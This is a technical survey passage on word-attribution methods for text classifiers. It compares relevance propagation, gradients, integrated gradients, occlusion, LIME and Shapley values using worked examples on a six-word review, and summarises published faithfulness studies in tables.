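In 2016, Arras and colleagues compared relevance propagation with sensitivity analysis on 20 Newsgroups, which has 11,314 training posts and 7,532 test posts. Their text CNN classified 80.2% of the test posts correctly. They ran word-deletion tests on the 4,963 test posts with at least 100 words. In posts the network had classified correctly, they deleted words starting with those most relevant to the true class. Accuracy fell fastest with relevance propagation, more slowly with sensitivity analysis, and most slowly with random deletion. In misclassified posts, they deleted the words with the lowest scores first. Relevance propagation corrected many of these decisions, while sensitivity analysis did worse than random deletion.

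The second test put sensitivity analysis at a disadvantage because its scores are never negative. Its lowest scores go to words with little influence, not to words that count against the true class. Relevance propagation on this network is also nearly identical to gradient times input, because the network has only one layer of filters. So the experiment supports multiplying the gradient by the input and keeping the sign, but it doesn't show that the propagation rule adds anything.

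Keeping the sign is not enough. Xiong, Ni'mah and colleagues (2018), in *Looking Deeper into Deep Learning Model*, compared relevance propagation with signed gradients on text CNNs for Yelp reviews and bank documents. Instead of deleting words, they set one number in every word vector to zero at a time, starting with the highest-scoring numbers. After 150 removals, accuracy on positive Yelp reviews was 2.1% with relevance propagation, 96.4% with signed gradients and 92.7% with random removals. A signed gradient can easily mislead here because a number of −1 with a gradient of 2 lowers the output by 2, so removing it helps the class. However, a method can look much better for one class than for the other in the same two-class decision. On negative reviews, relevance propagation did worse than chance, with accuracy still at 95.7% compared with 92.4% for random removals.

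Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network of Kim's design that sorted questions by the type of answer they call for. The words "how many" counted as evidence for a numeric answer, as expected, and so did "total number", which suggested a new rule for a hand-written classifier. They also found that the network wrongly treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. They gave only examples and did not measure how well the scores matched the network's behaviour. Given the equality above, a trace would probably have led to the same discoveries with a single run per question.

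### Flat regions and hidden runners-up

A gradient can be zero at an input that matters a great deal, a problem called saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient times input assigns nothing to x. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient along the path from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so x is assigned 2 × ½ = 1, which is the full change in the output.

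The final function that turns scores into probabilities also saturates. At a margin of 10 between two classes, the gradient of the probability is about 22,000 times smaller than that of the margin. But in a two-class text CNN without constants, every word's score shrinks by the same factor, so the proportions between words stay the same. Integrated gradients would divide the rise in the review's probability from 0.5 to 0.73 into +0.69 for "superb" and −0.46 for "dull", again a ratio of 3 to −2. Explaining the margin instead of the probability avoids the problem without extra steps.

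Saturation inside the network is more serious. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a convolutional network with two hidden layers after the pooling to recognise DNA sequences that contain both GATA and CAGATG. In the sequence they show, gradient times input missed GATA, while DeepLIFT found both patterns.

None of these methods gives "wonderful" any credit in the six-word review if the baseline is zero. Integrated gradients scales all the words together, so "superb" stays ahead of "wonderful" throughout. If we brought in "wonderful" first and "superb" afterwards, "wonderful" would get 2.5 and "superb" 0.5. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that completeness holds for any path from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues preferred the straight line because it gives equal credit to inputs that play interchangeable roles. Others later found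 counterexamples to their claims that the method is unique, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023). That paper also proves that each of four other sets of requirements does single it out. Someone who wants to know what would happen without "superb" might not need a method that meets those requirements.

Changing the baseline also changes the scores. Suppose "okay" scores 1, "good" scores 2 and "some" scores 0 for filter A, and all three score 0 for the other filters.

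| Baseline | superb | wonderful | dull | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vectors | 3 | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| "okay" in all six places | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| "some acting good music dull ending" | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |

The baseline in the last row replaces "wonderful" with "good" and "superb" with "some". The position of "wonderful" has the higher score for the first 80% of the path from this baseline to the review, so "wonderful" gets some credit. "Dull" gets none because it is in both texts. Each row correctly explains the difference from its own baseline, so an explanation needs to include its baseline.

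### Explanations that survive random weights

Replacing a network's trained weights with random ones destroys its ability to classify, so an explanation of its decisions should change too. Researchers found that some modified propagation rules produced nearly the same pictures after this replacement. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) traces this to rules that discard negative terms during the backward pass.

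A unit with a ReLU is active only if its weights point at least roughly in the direction of the input. If the backward pass adds up the weights of many active units and all the terms are positive, the components perpendicular to the input tend to cancel, and the sum points towards the input, even if the weights are random. Zheng and colleagues proved that for a network with one large, random hidden layer, the explanation approaches a copy of the input. An explanation for the label "dog" then looks good simply because it resembles the input photograph. The plain gradient keeps both positive and negative terms, so it does not have this bias towards the input.

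Their analysis concerns image networks and a rule that keeps only positive contributions, not the rule with ε given above. In a one-layer text CNN, the ε rule multiplies every slot score by an output weight, so randomising the output layer changes the scores directly. But the choice of winning n-grams doesn't depend on the output layer, so a display that only highlights their words would look the same with a random output layer. This is a good reason to show the signs and sizes of the scores.

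### Newer methods for larger networks

In *DLBacktrace*, Sankarapu, Chitroda and colleagues (2025) describe a tool from the company AryaXAI that passes relevance from a model's output back to its input without a baseline. They test it on loan records, photographs and film reviews, using BERT for the reviews. The method uses the weights of every layer and needs special rules for some layers, such as attention layers in transformers, although they call it model-agnostic.

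In its default mode, the printed formula makes negative contributions positive. With a starting relevance of 1 at the output layer of the six-word review, it gives +3 to the filter on which "superb" scored highest and +2 to the one on which "dull" did. These add up to 5, although the margin is 1, and they don't show that "dull" counted against the class. A second, contrastive mode keeps separate positive and negative scores for every unit. Anyone who has to justify or contest a decision would need that mode or the simpler gradient times input.

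Satkiewicz uses the path view to modify the gradient. The output of a ReLU network is a weighted sum over its open paths. But a unit barely above zero opens its paths as fully as a strongly active one, which may explain why gradients of deep networks look noisy. Satkiewicz's method replaces this on-off switch with a gradual one, but only during the backward pass. On three image networks, the resulting gradients looked much more like recognisable features. Satkiewicz calls the theory partly speculative and leaves max pooling out of the analysis. In a one-layer text CNN without constants, multiplying the gradient by the input already solves much of the problem, because the terms of a barely active filter add up to almost zero.

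Transformers pose a different difficulty because they multiply values that both depend on the text. If a network multiplies 2 by 3, gradient times input gives 6 to each factor, for a total of 12 instead of 6. Relevance propagation needs an extra rule for these products. One option that Shrikumar and colleagues derived in 2016 is to give each factor half. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same split of 3 and 3 without an extra rule, but takes many more passes through the network.

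Researchers also use gradients to estimate how changes inside a language model affect its output. They often run the model on two prompts, copy one internal value from the second run into the first, and measure how the output changes. This takes one forward pass per value. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, by multiplying the change in each value by its gradient.

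If we apply the same estimate to word vectors and choose zero as the new value, it becomes gradient times input with the sign reversed. We can then measure its error on the six-word review:

| Deleted words | Estimated change in the margin | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| superb | −3 | −0.5 |
| wonderful | 0 | 0 |
| dull | +2 | +2 |
| superb and wonderful | −3 | −3 |

The estimate is wrong only where the n-gram with the next-highest activation becomes the maximum. For any one filter in a one-layer text CNN, it can overstate how far the pooled value falls but never understate it, because the value can't fall below that n-gram's activation.

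Deleting only the words with large estimates and measuring the effect would save computation but miss some negations. If "not" lowers a filter's score for "is not useful" so far that max pooling selects another n-gram, the gradient for "not" through this filter is zero, yet deleting "not" could raise the pooled value.

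## Deleting words and sampling subsets

Occlusion measures the effect of deleting a word, which gradient times input only estimates. We delete each word in turn, run the network again and record how far the margin falls. This normally takes one forward pass per word, but in a text CNN with one layer of filters, caching the slot scores lets us make 50 single deletions with less than a fifth of the computation of one ordinary pass. Occlusion can also catch a negation that the trace leaves out, such as the "not" in "is not useful".

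*Explaining Sentiment Classification* (Rajwadi, Glackin and colleagues, 2019) applied occlusion to a network with three layers of filters that classified 90.5% of IMDB reviews correctly. The network gave "What an AMAZING!!! movie, brilliant and outstanding" a probability of 0.991 of being positive. The probability fell to 0.956 without "amazing", 0.958 without "brilliant" and 0.968 without "outstanding". These drops look small because the function that turns scores into probabilities is nearly flat near 1. Converted back to a margin, the score falls from about 4.7 to 3.1 without "amazing", a loss of a third. The effects of single deletions need not add up to the original value on either scale. Here the drops for all seven words total only 0.11 in probability but about 6 in margin, which is more than the original 4.7.

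### Fitting a linear model to thinned texts

LIME (2016) deletes many words at once. The version in *TextExplainer*, from the classifier-explanation library ELI5, makes 5,000 copies of a text by default and removes random words from each. It runs the classifier on every copy, then trains a simple linear model to predict the classifier's answers from the remaining words and two-word phrases. The linear model's weights are the attributions. With cached slot scores, running a one-layer text CNN on 5,000 copies of a 50-word text takes about as much computation as 17 forward passes.

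A linear model fitted to all 64 versions of the six-word review, with each version counted equally, gives "superb" 1.75, "wonderful" 1.25 and "dull" −2. If the sampled copies instead keep each word with a probability of 90%, the scores are 0.75, 0.25 and −2. "Superb" adds 0.5 to the margin when "wonderful" is present and 3 when it is missing, so its score at 90% is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.75. A LIME explanation therefore depends on how many words the sampling removes and how much more weight the fit gives to copies close to the original.

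The linear model can also fit badly. In the equally weighted case, it is wrong by 0.625 on each of the 64 versions, because it can't represent a word that matters less when another is present. ELI5 checks for bad fit by comparing the linear model with the classifier on new texts with words deleted. For an artificial classifier that checked whether a text had an odd number of characters, the two agreed only 79% of the time, which exposed the problem. For a classifier that used fragments of words, they agreed 92% of the time, although the explanation in terms of whole words was wrong. The texts used for the check, like those used to fit the linear model, had lost only whole words, so the check could reveal little about fragments.

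### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members. For a text, we start with all words deleted and add them back one at a time. A word's Shapley value is the average amount by which it raises the margin over all possible orders:

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of words that does not include word i. Here v(S) is the margin when we keep only the words in S, and N is the number of words in the text. The first factor is the share of all orderings of the N words in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

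"Superb" adds 3 in the half of the review's 720 orders where it comes before "wonderful" and 0.5 in the other half, so its value is the average, 1.75. "Wonderful" adds 2.5 when it comes before "superb" and nothing when it comes after, which averages to 1.25. "Dull" always subtracts 2.

| Method | superb | wonderful | dull | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | 3 | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 0.5 | 0 | −2 | −1.5 |
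| Linear fit, 90% of words kept | 0.75 | 0.25 | −2 | −1 |
| Linear fit, all versions equal | 1.75 | 1.25 | −2 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1.75 | 1.25 | −2 | 1 |

All the methods give the same value for "dull", which has no substitute. Their values for "superb" differ because its effect depends on whether "wonderful" is there to replace it. Occlusion measures the effect with the substitute present, while the Shapley value averages over both cases. Someone who wants to know whether the review would have passed without "superb" needs occlusion's 0.5. The Shapley value is better for dividing the margin among the words. According to *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018), it is the only division with three properties: the values add up to the total change, words that always have the same effect get the same value, and a word whose effect is at least as large in one model as in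 another, for every subset, gets at least as large a value in the first model.

### Exact values by sorting

Using the formula directly requires computing the margin for all 2^N subsets. In *Model Explainability in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing*, Gholizadeh and Zhou (2021) rated gradients and mapping filters to n-grams as cheap to compute, LIME as expensive, and SHAP, a family of methods built on Shapley values, as "unaffordable". This is too pessimistic for many text CNNs.

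The shortcut comes from the airport game. Several planes share a runway, which must be long enough for the largest. The airport wants to divide the cost fairly among them. Littlechild and Owen showed in 1973 that the Shapley value splits the cost of each stretch equally among the planes that need it. If one plane needs 2.5 kilometres and another needs 3, they split the cost of the first 2.5 kilometres and the second plane pays for the rest. *Computing Shapley values in the plane* (2018) defines the game as taking a maximum, and notes that sorting solves it in time proportional to N log N.

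Max pooling takes a maximum too. The following derivation for text CNNs is not from a published paper, although *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) credits Lundberg and Lee with an exact method for max pooling in 2017 that needs about N² evaluations. Suppose all filters have width one and, apart from constants, only a weighted sum follows the pooling. For each filter, we replace negative scores with zero and sort the words' scores from lowest to highest, x_1 to x_N, with x_0 = 0. The word in place k then gets

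Σ_{m=1}^{k} (x_m − x_{m−1}) / (N − m + 1)

The Shapley value of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the Shapley values, so we multiply each filter's result by its output weight and add the products. In the review, "superb" and "wonderful" share the first 2.5 of filter A equally, at 1.25 each, and "superb" gets the remaining 0.5. For 300 filters and 50 words, the sorting takes about 85,000 comparisons, or 2% of a forward pass through such a network.

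Shapley values are easy to compute even for the covering network described earlier, in which finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-complete. For the text "oak elm ash fir yew", each filter's value of 1 is split equally among the words that cover it. "Ash" gets 2, "oak" and "elm" get 1.5 each, and "fir" and "yew" get 0.5 each. The smallest sufficient set is "oak" and "elm". It excludes "ash", the word with the highest Shapley value, so computing Shapley values doesn't solve the harder problem of finding that set.

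Wider filters take more work because deleting a word changes several n-gram scores at once, but we can still avoid listing all subsets. For a filter of width three, a program can move through the text once and count the subsets of each size in which no n-gram scores above a chosen threshold. It only has to track how many words it has kept so far and whether it kept each of the last two. A 50-word text has 48 such n-grams, each with seven ways to keep at least one word, so at most 336 thresholds matter. Repeating the count with each word always kept and then always deleted gives the exact Shapley values. The work grows polynomially with the text's length but exponentially with the filter's width.

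The shortcut works only if the margin is a sum over filters. It fails if there is a hidden layer after the pooling, or if we explain the class itself instead of the margin. For example, if every word has its own filter, the Shapley values of the margin are the words' weighted scores. But the class is decided by a weighted vote, and computing exact Shapley values for weighted votes is a well-known hard problem.

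Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, found a similar contrast for ensembles of decision trees. Exact values take polynomial time if the trees predict a number, but are hard to compute if they vote on a class. They also proved that exact values are hard to compute for several kinds of neural network, even with a single fixed replacement for deleted features. Exact values are tractable for models that multiply one similarity score per feature (*Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods*, 2025) and for networks with binary values, if their width and the number of connections per unit stay fixed (*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, 2025).

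*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) handles networks without such structure by grouping subsets and computing upper and lower bounds for a whole group at once. It splits a group only if the bounds differ. For a convolutional network that recognises digits, the method found exact values for 64 regions of an image in 34 seconds. It could cover all 2^64 subsets in that time because the output was constant across many of them. On tabular data, it found exact values for up to 25 features. It bounded the values to within 10% of the output for one dataset with 60 features, but failed on three datasets with fewer features.

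### Sampled values vary from run to run

Most software estimates Shapley values by sampling. One approach averages over random orders, each of which takes about one forward pass per word. Kernel SHAP, from 2017, fits a linear model to random subsets, as LIME does, but weights them so that using every subset would give the Shapley values. *SHAP values for Explaining CNN-based Text Classification Models* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual number of samples as 2M + 2^11 for M features, or 2,148 for a 50-word text.

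Zhao and colleagues applied kernel SHAP to a text CNN for electronics reviews, with the network's 150 pooled values, rather than the words, as the features. They assigned each filter's score to the n-gram that activated it most, then merged overlapping n-grams. In one review, that n-gram was "extremely pleased" or a phrase around it for several filters, and the merged phrase "am extremely pleased with" had a score of 3.749.

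After the pooling, this network had only a weighted sum and the function that turns it into a probability. Some of the printed scores exceed 1, so they apparently explain the margin. If so, each filter's exact Shapley value is its output weight times the difference between its pooled value and its average pooled value, and no sampling is necessary. As in the trace, a runner-up such as "wonderful" gets no credit. Zhao and colleagues also argued that a few subsets give accurate values, but they tested this on a linear function of ten variables, the easiest case for a linear fit.

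Text classifiers can be much harder to sample. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, explained BERT's decisions on 500 Yelp reviews five times, changing only the random seed. They measured the correlation between the runs' word rankings, where 1 means identical rankings.

| Method | Rank correlation between runs | Top-five words in common | Seconds per review |
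|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, 200 samples | 0.16 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Kernel SHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.37 | 2.5 | 33 |
| Kernel SHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.63 | 3.7 | 123 |
| 25 random orders | 0.84 | 3.4 | 184 |

With 200 samples, two runs typically shared only one of their five most important words. Rankings were less stable for longer texts. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because a few words or n-grams can decide the class, and a random sample may miss the combinations that matter.

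Training a second BERT model to predict the values, an approach called amortisation, avoids sampling for every new text. This model takes under 50 milliseconds per text and always gives the same answer. On Yelp reviews, its rankings had a correlation of 0.61 with those from 25 random orders, compared with 0.51 for kernel SHAP with 2,000 samples. On MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, its correlation was 0.42, compared with 0.60 for kernel SHAP.

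About 5,000 training reviews were enough for good results, but computing their values at 184 seconds each takes more than ten days on one graphics processor. This approach saves time over running kernel SHAP with 2,000 samples on every review only after about 27,500 reviews. For a one-layer text CNN, exact values or a large cached sample would usually be better.

### Getting more from each pass

Researchers have since found ways to get more accurate values from the same number of passes. A common method is to test every subset together with its complement, the words it leaves out. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) proved why this helps. The part of the margin that is the same for a subset and its complement has no effect on the Shapley values, and pairing removes it from the estimate. Pairing a random order of the words with its reverse helps in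 a similar way. In the six-word review, "superb" comes before "wonderful" in one of the two orders and after it in the other, so its effects of 3 and 0.5 average to exactly 1.75. Two opposite orders always give exact values if words interact only in pairs.

Fumagalli and colleagues used this result to build a new estimator, which had the best average rank on eight datasets. An earlier method did better than the new one on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with 14 features and 1,440 passes. Its mean squared error was one-twentieth that of random orders. But 14 features have only 16,384 subsets, so one could have tested them all. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds combinations of words to kernel SHAP's linear model, but on the same DistilBERT task, the version with combinations of up to three words did no better than an improved kernel SHAP without combinations.

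Other methods look for interactions between words. In "Her acting never fails to impress", an example from *SPEX* (2025), "never" and "fails" have a joint effect that separate scores for the two words would not show. SPEX assumes that only a few such combinations matter, and needs about 20,000 passes to find combinations of up to five among 100 features. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) noticed in *ProxySPEX* that when a large combination matters, its smaller parts usually matter too. Their method fits decision trees, which are good at finding such nested patterns, to the classifier's answers on masked texts and reads the interactions from the trees. It matched the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth of the passes, but still needed at least 4,096 per review for IMDB reviews of 256 to 512 words.

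Because the trees may differ from the classifier, *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) adds a correction. It computes exact values for the trees, then uses the same samples to estimate the values of the remaining error. Across 54 datasets, some of them text, this method was more accurate than ProxySPEX. The correction reliably improves scores for single words, but for interactions among three or more, it can add more noise than it removes.

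Chen and colleagues reduce the number of passes by assuming that a word interacts only with its neighbours. Their L-Shapley computes Shapley values within a small window and deletes everything outside it. With one neighbour on each side, it needs four passes per word. Max pooling violates the assumption because it keeps only the strongest match for each filter, so words can interact however far apart they are. In the six-word review, this version of L-Shapley gives "superb" 3, "wonderful" 2.5 and "dull" −2, which sum to 3.5 instead of 1. It finds all the important words but gives the praise almost twice as much credit as it should.

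### Texts that nobody would write

Texts with words deleted look very little like the texts a network learned from. One of ELI5's altered copies of a post about kidney stones begins "As my kidney, isn' any can". A classifier may behave erratically on such input, and an explanation based on it may reveal little about how the classifier treats real texts.

The objection is weakest for a text CNN with filters of width one and only a weighted sum after the pooling, because deleting a word doesn't change any other word's score. With wider filters, deletion can create n-grams that hardly anyone would write, such as "It not heartwarming", an example from Chen and colleagues. Their proposed method, C-Shapley, tests only runs of consecutive words from the original text. These runs are more natural, but a short run can't show that a distant word would produce a filter's highest score.

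Another approach is to replace deleted words with a token the network was trained with. ProxySPEX uses the mask token from BERT's training, and Yang and colleagues use padding. Text CNNs are also trained with padding, but at the ends of texts, not scattered through the middle. The classifier can also be trained on texts with deletions, as Bassan, Eliav and Gur did with BERT. Such texts then resemble its training data, but the explanations again apply only to the retrained network.

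Infilling replaces the deleted words with others that fit the context, usually chosen by a language model. The texts look natural, but the new words can restore what we tried to remove. A model that fills the gap in "___ acting wonderful music" may well choose another word of praise, so deleting "superb" would seem to have little effect. Infilling can also give credit to a word that the network ignores. If people mostly mention music when they liked a film, keeping "music" makes the infilled words more favourable, even though filter C has an output weight of zero. Exact Shapley values can also be much harder to compute when the replacements depend on the words we keep. Marzouk and colleagues list this computation as NP-hard even for linear models when the replacements come from a dataset.

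Staying very close to the original text also has a drawback. When ELI5 changed at most three characters per copy, the linear model predicted the class of nearly every copy correctly but estimated the probabilities badly. Almost all the copies still belonged to the original class, so they contained too little information about what would change the decision.

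## Testing attributions, and what more computation buys

An explanation is plausible if its reasons make sense to people and faithful if they are the reasons the network used, so it can be one without the other. For example, the surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in the 20 Newsgroups posts, 11 of them in the electronics group, so a text CNN could easily learn it as a sign of electronics. In one electronics post, relevance propagation marked the name as evidence, but the person who highlighted relevant words by hand did not. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, use this example to argue that a good explanation should reflect what the network attends to, even if people would attend to something else.

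*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that are not equivalent. One test is whether the attributions add up to the change in the output, which integrated gradients passes by construction. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two stricter conditions. The attributions must predict the effect of a stated kind of change to within a stated tolerance, and the model must have been trained on such changes. Gradients fail the first condition because they describe the effect of tiny changes, not of removing a word. Word deletion fails the second if the model was not trained on texts with gaps.

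### What each test can show

In a masking test, we replace words with a placeholder, starting with those the explanation ranks as most important, and measure how fast the classifier's performance falls. A fast fall means the decision depends on the top-ranked words, at least in texts full of placeholders. But an exact explanation, such as the trace, can do badly on this test. In the six-word review, Shapley values rank "superb" and "wonderful" highest, and deleting those two flips the class. The trace gives "wonderful" the same score as "acting", "music" and "ending", so deleting words in the trace's order may take five deletions.

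Researchers can also construct texts in which they know the cause of the decision. They might plant a made-up word that always goes with one class, or join sentences from documents of different classes. Such tests show whether a method finds causes of that kind, which are usually simpler than natural ones.

Randomising the network's weights, as described earlier, can expose a bad explanation if the explanation stays the same. Passing this test proves little, though, because arbitrary numbers computed from the weights would also change. Comparing an explanation with the words people highlight measures its plausibility, but a faithful explanation of a bad classifier should disagree with people.

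### Do cheap methods win?

In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020), Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues compared gradient methods with occlusion, LIME and sampled Shapley values. They applied these methods to a text CNN, BERT and an LSTM (a network that reads a text word by word). The datasets were e-SNLI (a version of SNLI with human highlights), film reviews averaging 835 words, and tweets labelled by sentiment. For each pairing of network type and dataset, they trained five networks from different random starting weights.

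They measured five properties of each method. Three were how well its scores agree with human highlights, how well they predict the network's confidence, and how the method does on a test that masks words in steps of 10%. The other two were forms of consistency: whether networks with similar hidden values get similar explanations for the same text, and whether texts with similar hidden values get similar explanations from the same network.

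The table shows their results for the text CNN on e-SNLI, reviews and tweets, in that order. A gradient method produces 300 numbers per word, which they combined by taking either the mean or the length of the vector, which ignores signs. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass. FLOPs are arithmetic operations.

| Method | Average of the five properties | Masking test (lower is better) | Reported FLOPs |
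|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.21 / 0.47 / 0.38 | 56 / 49 / 56 | 6,120 / 94,100 / 4,620 |
| Gradient, length | 0.88 / 0.80 / 0.63 | 34 / 49 / 36 | 10,600 / 4,290 / 4,160 |
| Gradient times input, length | 0.88 / 0.76 / 0.64 | 32 / 49 / 36 | 10,600 / 4,090 / 4,120 |
| Gradient times input, mean | 0.58 / 0.66 / 0.61 | 47 / 62 / 64 | 10,700 / 4,270 / 4,160 |
| Guided backpropagation, length | 0.88 / 0.79 / 0.63 | 34 / 50 / 36 | 10,700 / 4,210 / 4,140 |
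| Guided backpropagation, mean | 0.40 / 0.35 / 0.44 | 48 / 67 / 45 | 10,800 / 4,270 / 4,320 |
| Occlusion | 0.55 / 0.41 / 0.59 | 54 / 60 / 61 | 60,600 / 336,000 / 14,000 |
| LIME | 0.57 / 0.57 / 0.68 | 56 / 59 / 66 | 18,100 / 53.9 million / 15,200 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.46 / 0.65 / 0.63 | 52 / 60 / 65 | 37.9 million / 12.6 million / 4.53 million |

In each of the nine combinations of network and dataset, a gradient method had the best or second-best average, and LIME came first in two. Atanasova and colleagues concluded that Shapley sampling, LIME and occlusion take more time and are considerably less faithful than gradient methods.

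The FLOPs in the paper's table can't be literal counts. One forward pass of the paper's CNN on an average film review takes more than 100 million multiply-adds, but the table lists about 4,000 FLOPs for a gradient. It also lists 94,100 for random scores on reviews, which can be generated without running the network. The figures can only suggest that Shapley sampling took at least a thousand times as much computation as a gradient. The paper doesn't give the number of samples that Shapley sampling and LIME used, and we can't work it out from these figures, so both methods may have had too few.

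Too few samples can't be the whole explanation, because occlusion doesn't sample and did badly too. The mean of gradient times input also did about as badly as Shapley sampling in the masking test, though it takes a single backward pass. What separates good from bad results here is how a method treats signs. All the methods that did well ignore them, and all those that did badly keep them. (The plain gradient did equally well with the mean, apparently because the method takes absolute values first.)

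Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the mean does badly because averaging so many numbers smooths out the differences. But the mean of 300 products is their sum divided by 300, so it ranks words exactly as ordinary gradient times input does. Tracing the class score also gives this ranking in a CNN like theirs, which has one layer of filters and a weighted sum.

There is no obvious reason for signed scores to do worse than random ones. Masking the words that most support a class should lower that class's score quickly, and Shapley values also allow for replacements such as "wonderful". On tweets, the signed scores matched human highlights better than random scores did, with agreement of 0.74 for the mean of gradient times input and 0.79 for Shapley sampling, compared with 0.57 for random scores. On reviews, the same two methods predicted the CNN's confidence with average errors of 0.07 and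 0.08, compared with 0.13 for the methods that ignore signs. The masking test may have handled signs or classes in a way that put signed scores at a disadvantage, but the published results don't show whether it did. In the 2016 deletion test by Arras and colleagues, signed scores did better than unsigned ones.

So the study is poor evidence that methods requiring less computation are more faithful than those requiring more. It does show that a great deal of extra computation can bring no measurable benefit. The results for long reviews are particularly weak, because even the best gradient methods only tied with random scores there.

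Atanasova and colleagues also applied attribution methods to untrained networks with random weights. On tweets, the agreement between gradient lengths and human highlights was 0.60 for the untrained CNN and 0.82 for the trained one. Random scores reached 0.57, so nearly all the agreement beyond chance came from training. Chance agreement is high because people had highlighted about half the words in a typical tweet.

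### Texts with a known cause

In 2018, Poerner and colleagues built hybrid documents by shuffling the sentences of test documents and joining them ten at a time. A network classified each hybrid, and an explanation counted as a hit if the word it ranked highest came from a document of the predicted class. Because the sentences stay intact, this test avoids the broken texts that masking produces. One of the networks was a text CNN with one layer of width-five filters.

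| Method | Yelp, explaining the class score | Yelp, explaining the probability | Newsgroups, explaining the class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 66% | 66% | 21% |
| Gradient, length | 68% | 74% | 79% |
| Gradient times input | 86% | 95% | 89% |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 87% | 96% | 89% |
| Relevance propagation | 86% | – | 89% |
| Occlusion | 61% | – | 82% |
| LIME on substrings, 3,000 samples | 91% | 94% | 89% |

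Gradient times input did far better than gradient length on the Yelp reviews, the reverse of the 2020 masking test. A hybrid review usually contains both praise and complaints, and a method that ignores signs can't show which of them supports the class. Taking 50 steps instead of one added one percentage point, as we would expect, since the one-step and 50-step methods are nearly equal in such a network.

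The choice of output to explain made a larger difference. The positive class's score leaves out a word's effect on the negative class. With two classes, the probability depends only on the margin between their scores, so its gradient reflects the word's effect on both. Explaining the probability instead of the positive class's score raised gradient times input from 86% to 95% without extra computation. Tracing the margin would give the same ranking, and therefore the same 95%.

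Occlusion did worse on Yelp than picking a word at random, probably in part because ten sentences often contain several words of praise that can replace each other. Hiding seven words at a time raised its score to 70%. No method could be expected to reach 100%, because a sentence from a favourable review may itself be a complaint.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted made-up tokens in the training data of an LSTM and BERT. Under the first rule, one token determined the class. Under the second, a token counted only if another was present. Under the third, the order of two tokens determined the class. To check that the networks had learned these rules, the researchers tested them on texts labeled by the same rules. Networks trained with the planted tokens got at least 99.7% right, and those trained without them got 50%. The table shows the share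 of the planted tokens that each method ranked at the top on SST-2, for the three rules in that order.

| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 95 / 50 / 51% | 99 / 99 / 100% |
| Gradient times input | 100 / 76 / 92% | 29 / 58 / 31% |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 100 / 72 / 83% | 29 / 58 / 31% |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 100 / 84 / 85% | 98 / 88 / 77% |

Gradient length was the best method for BERT, but for the LSTM it typically found only one of two planted tokens. A ranking of methods therefore doesn't carry over from one type of network to another, and Bastings and colleagues didn't test a CNN.

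In their experiments with the rule about word order in long film reviews, LIME on BERT found 44% of the tokens with 100 copies of each text, 70% with 1,000 and 71% with 3,000. Increasing integrated gradients from 100 to 1,000 steps rarely made a difference. But replacing the zero baseline with BERT's mask token raised the method's score for single tokens in film reviews from 59% to 99%, without additional passes through the model.

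### Explanations in people's hands

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, tested whether people could use explanations of text CNNs. They tried nine methods on Amazon reviews, with 367 participants, and on abstracts of papers in computer science, mathematics and physics, with 121. The participants had three tasks:

- choose the better of two networks by comparing the words each had relied on;
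- guess which class a network had predicted with high confidence, given only its three top pieces of evidence;
- guess the true class of a text the network was unsure about, given evidence for and against the prediction.

A confident correct answer scored 1 and a hesitant one 0.5, with the same amounts subtracted for wrong answers. Half the texts in each task were ones the networks had misclassified. The table gives the average scores for reviews and abstracts.

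| Method | Choose the network | Guess the prediction | Judge an uncertain case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.02 / −0.11 | 0.06 / 0.07 | 0.05 / 0.01 |
| LIME, 5,000 copies | −0.02 / 0.03 | 0.69 / 0.70 | 0.02 / −0.02 |
| Relevance propagation, words | 0.00 / −0.03 | 0.13 / 0.26 | −0.02 / −0.06 |
| Relevance propagation, n-grams | −0.07 / 0.12 | 0.26 / 0.44 | 0.08 / 0.17 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.07 / −0.03 | 0.65 / 0.53 | 0.05 / 0.06 |
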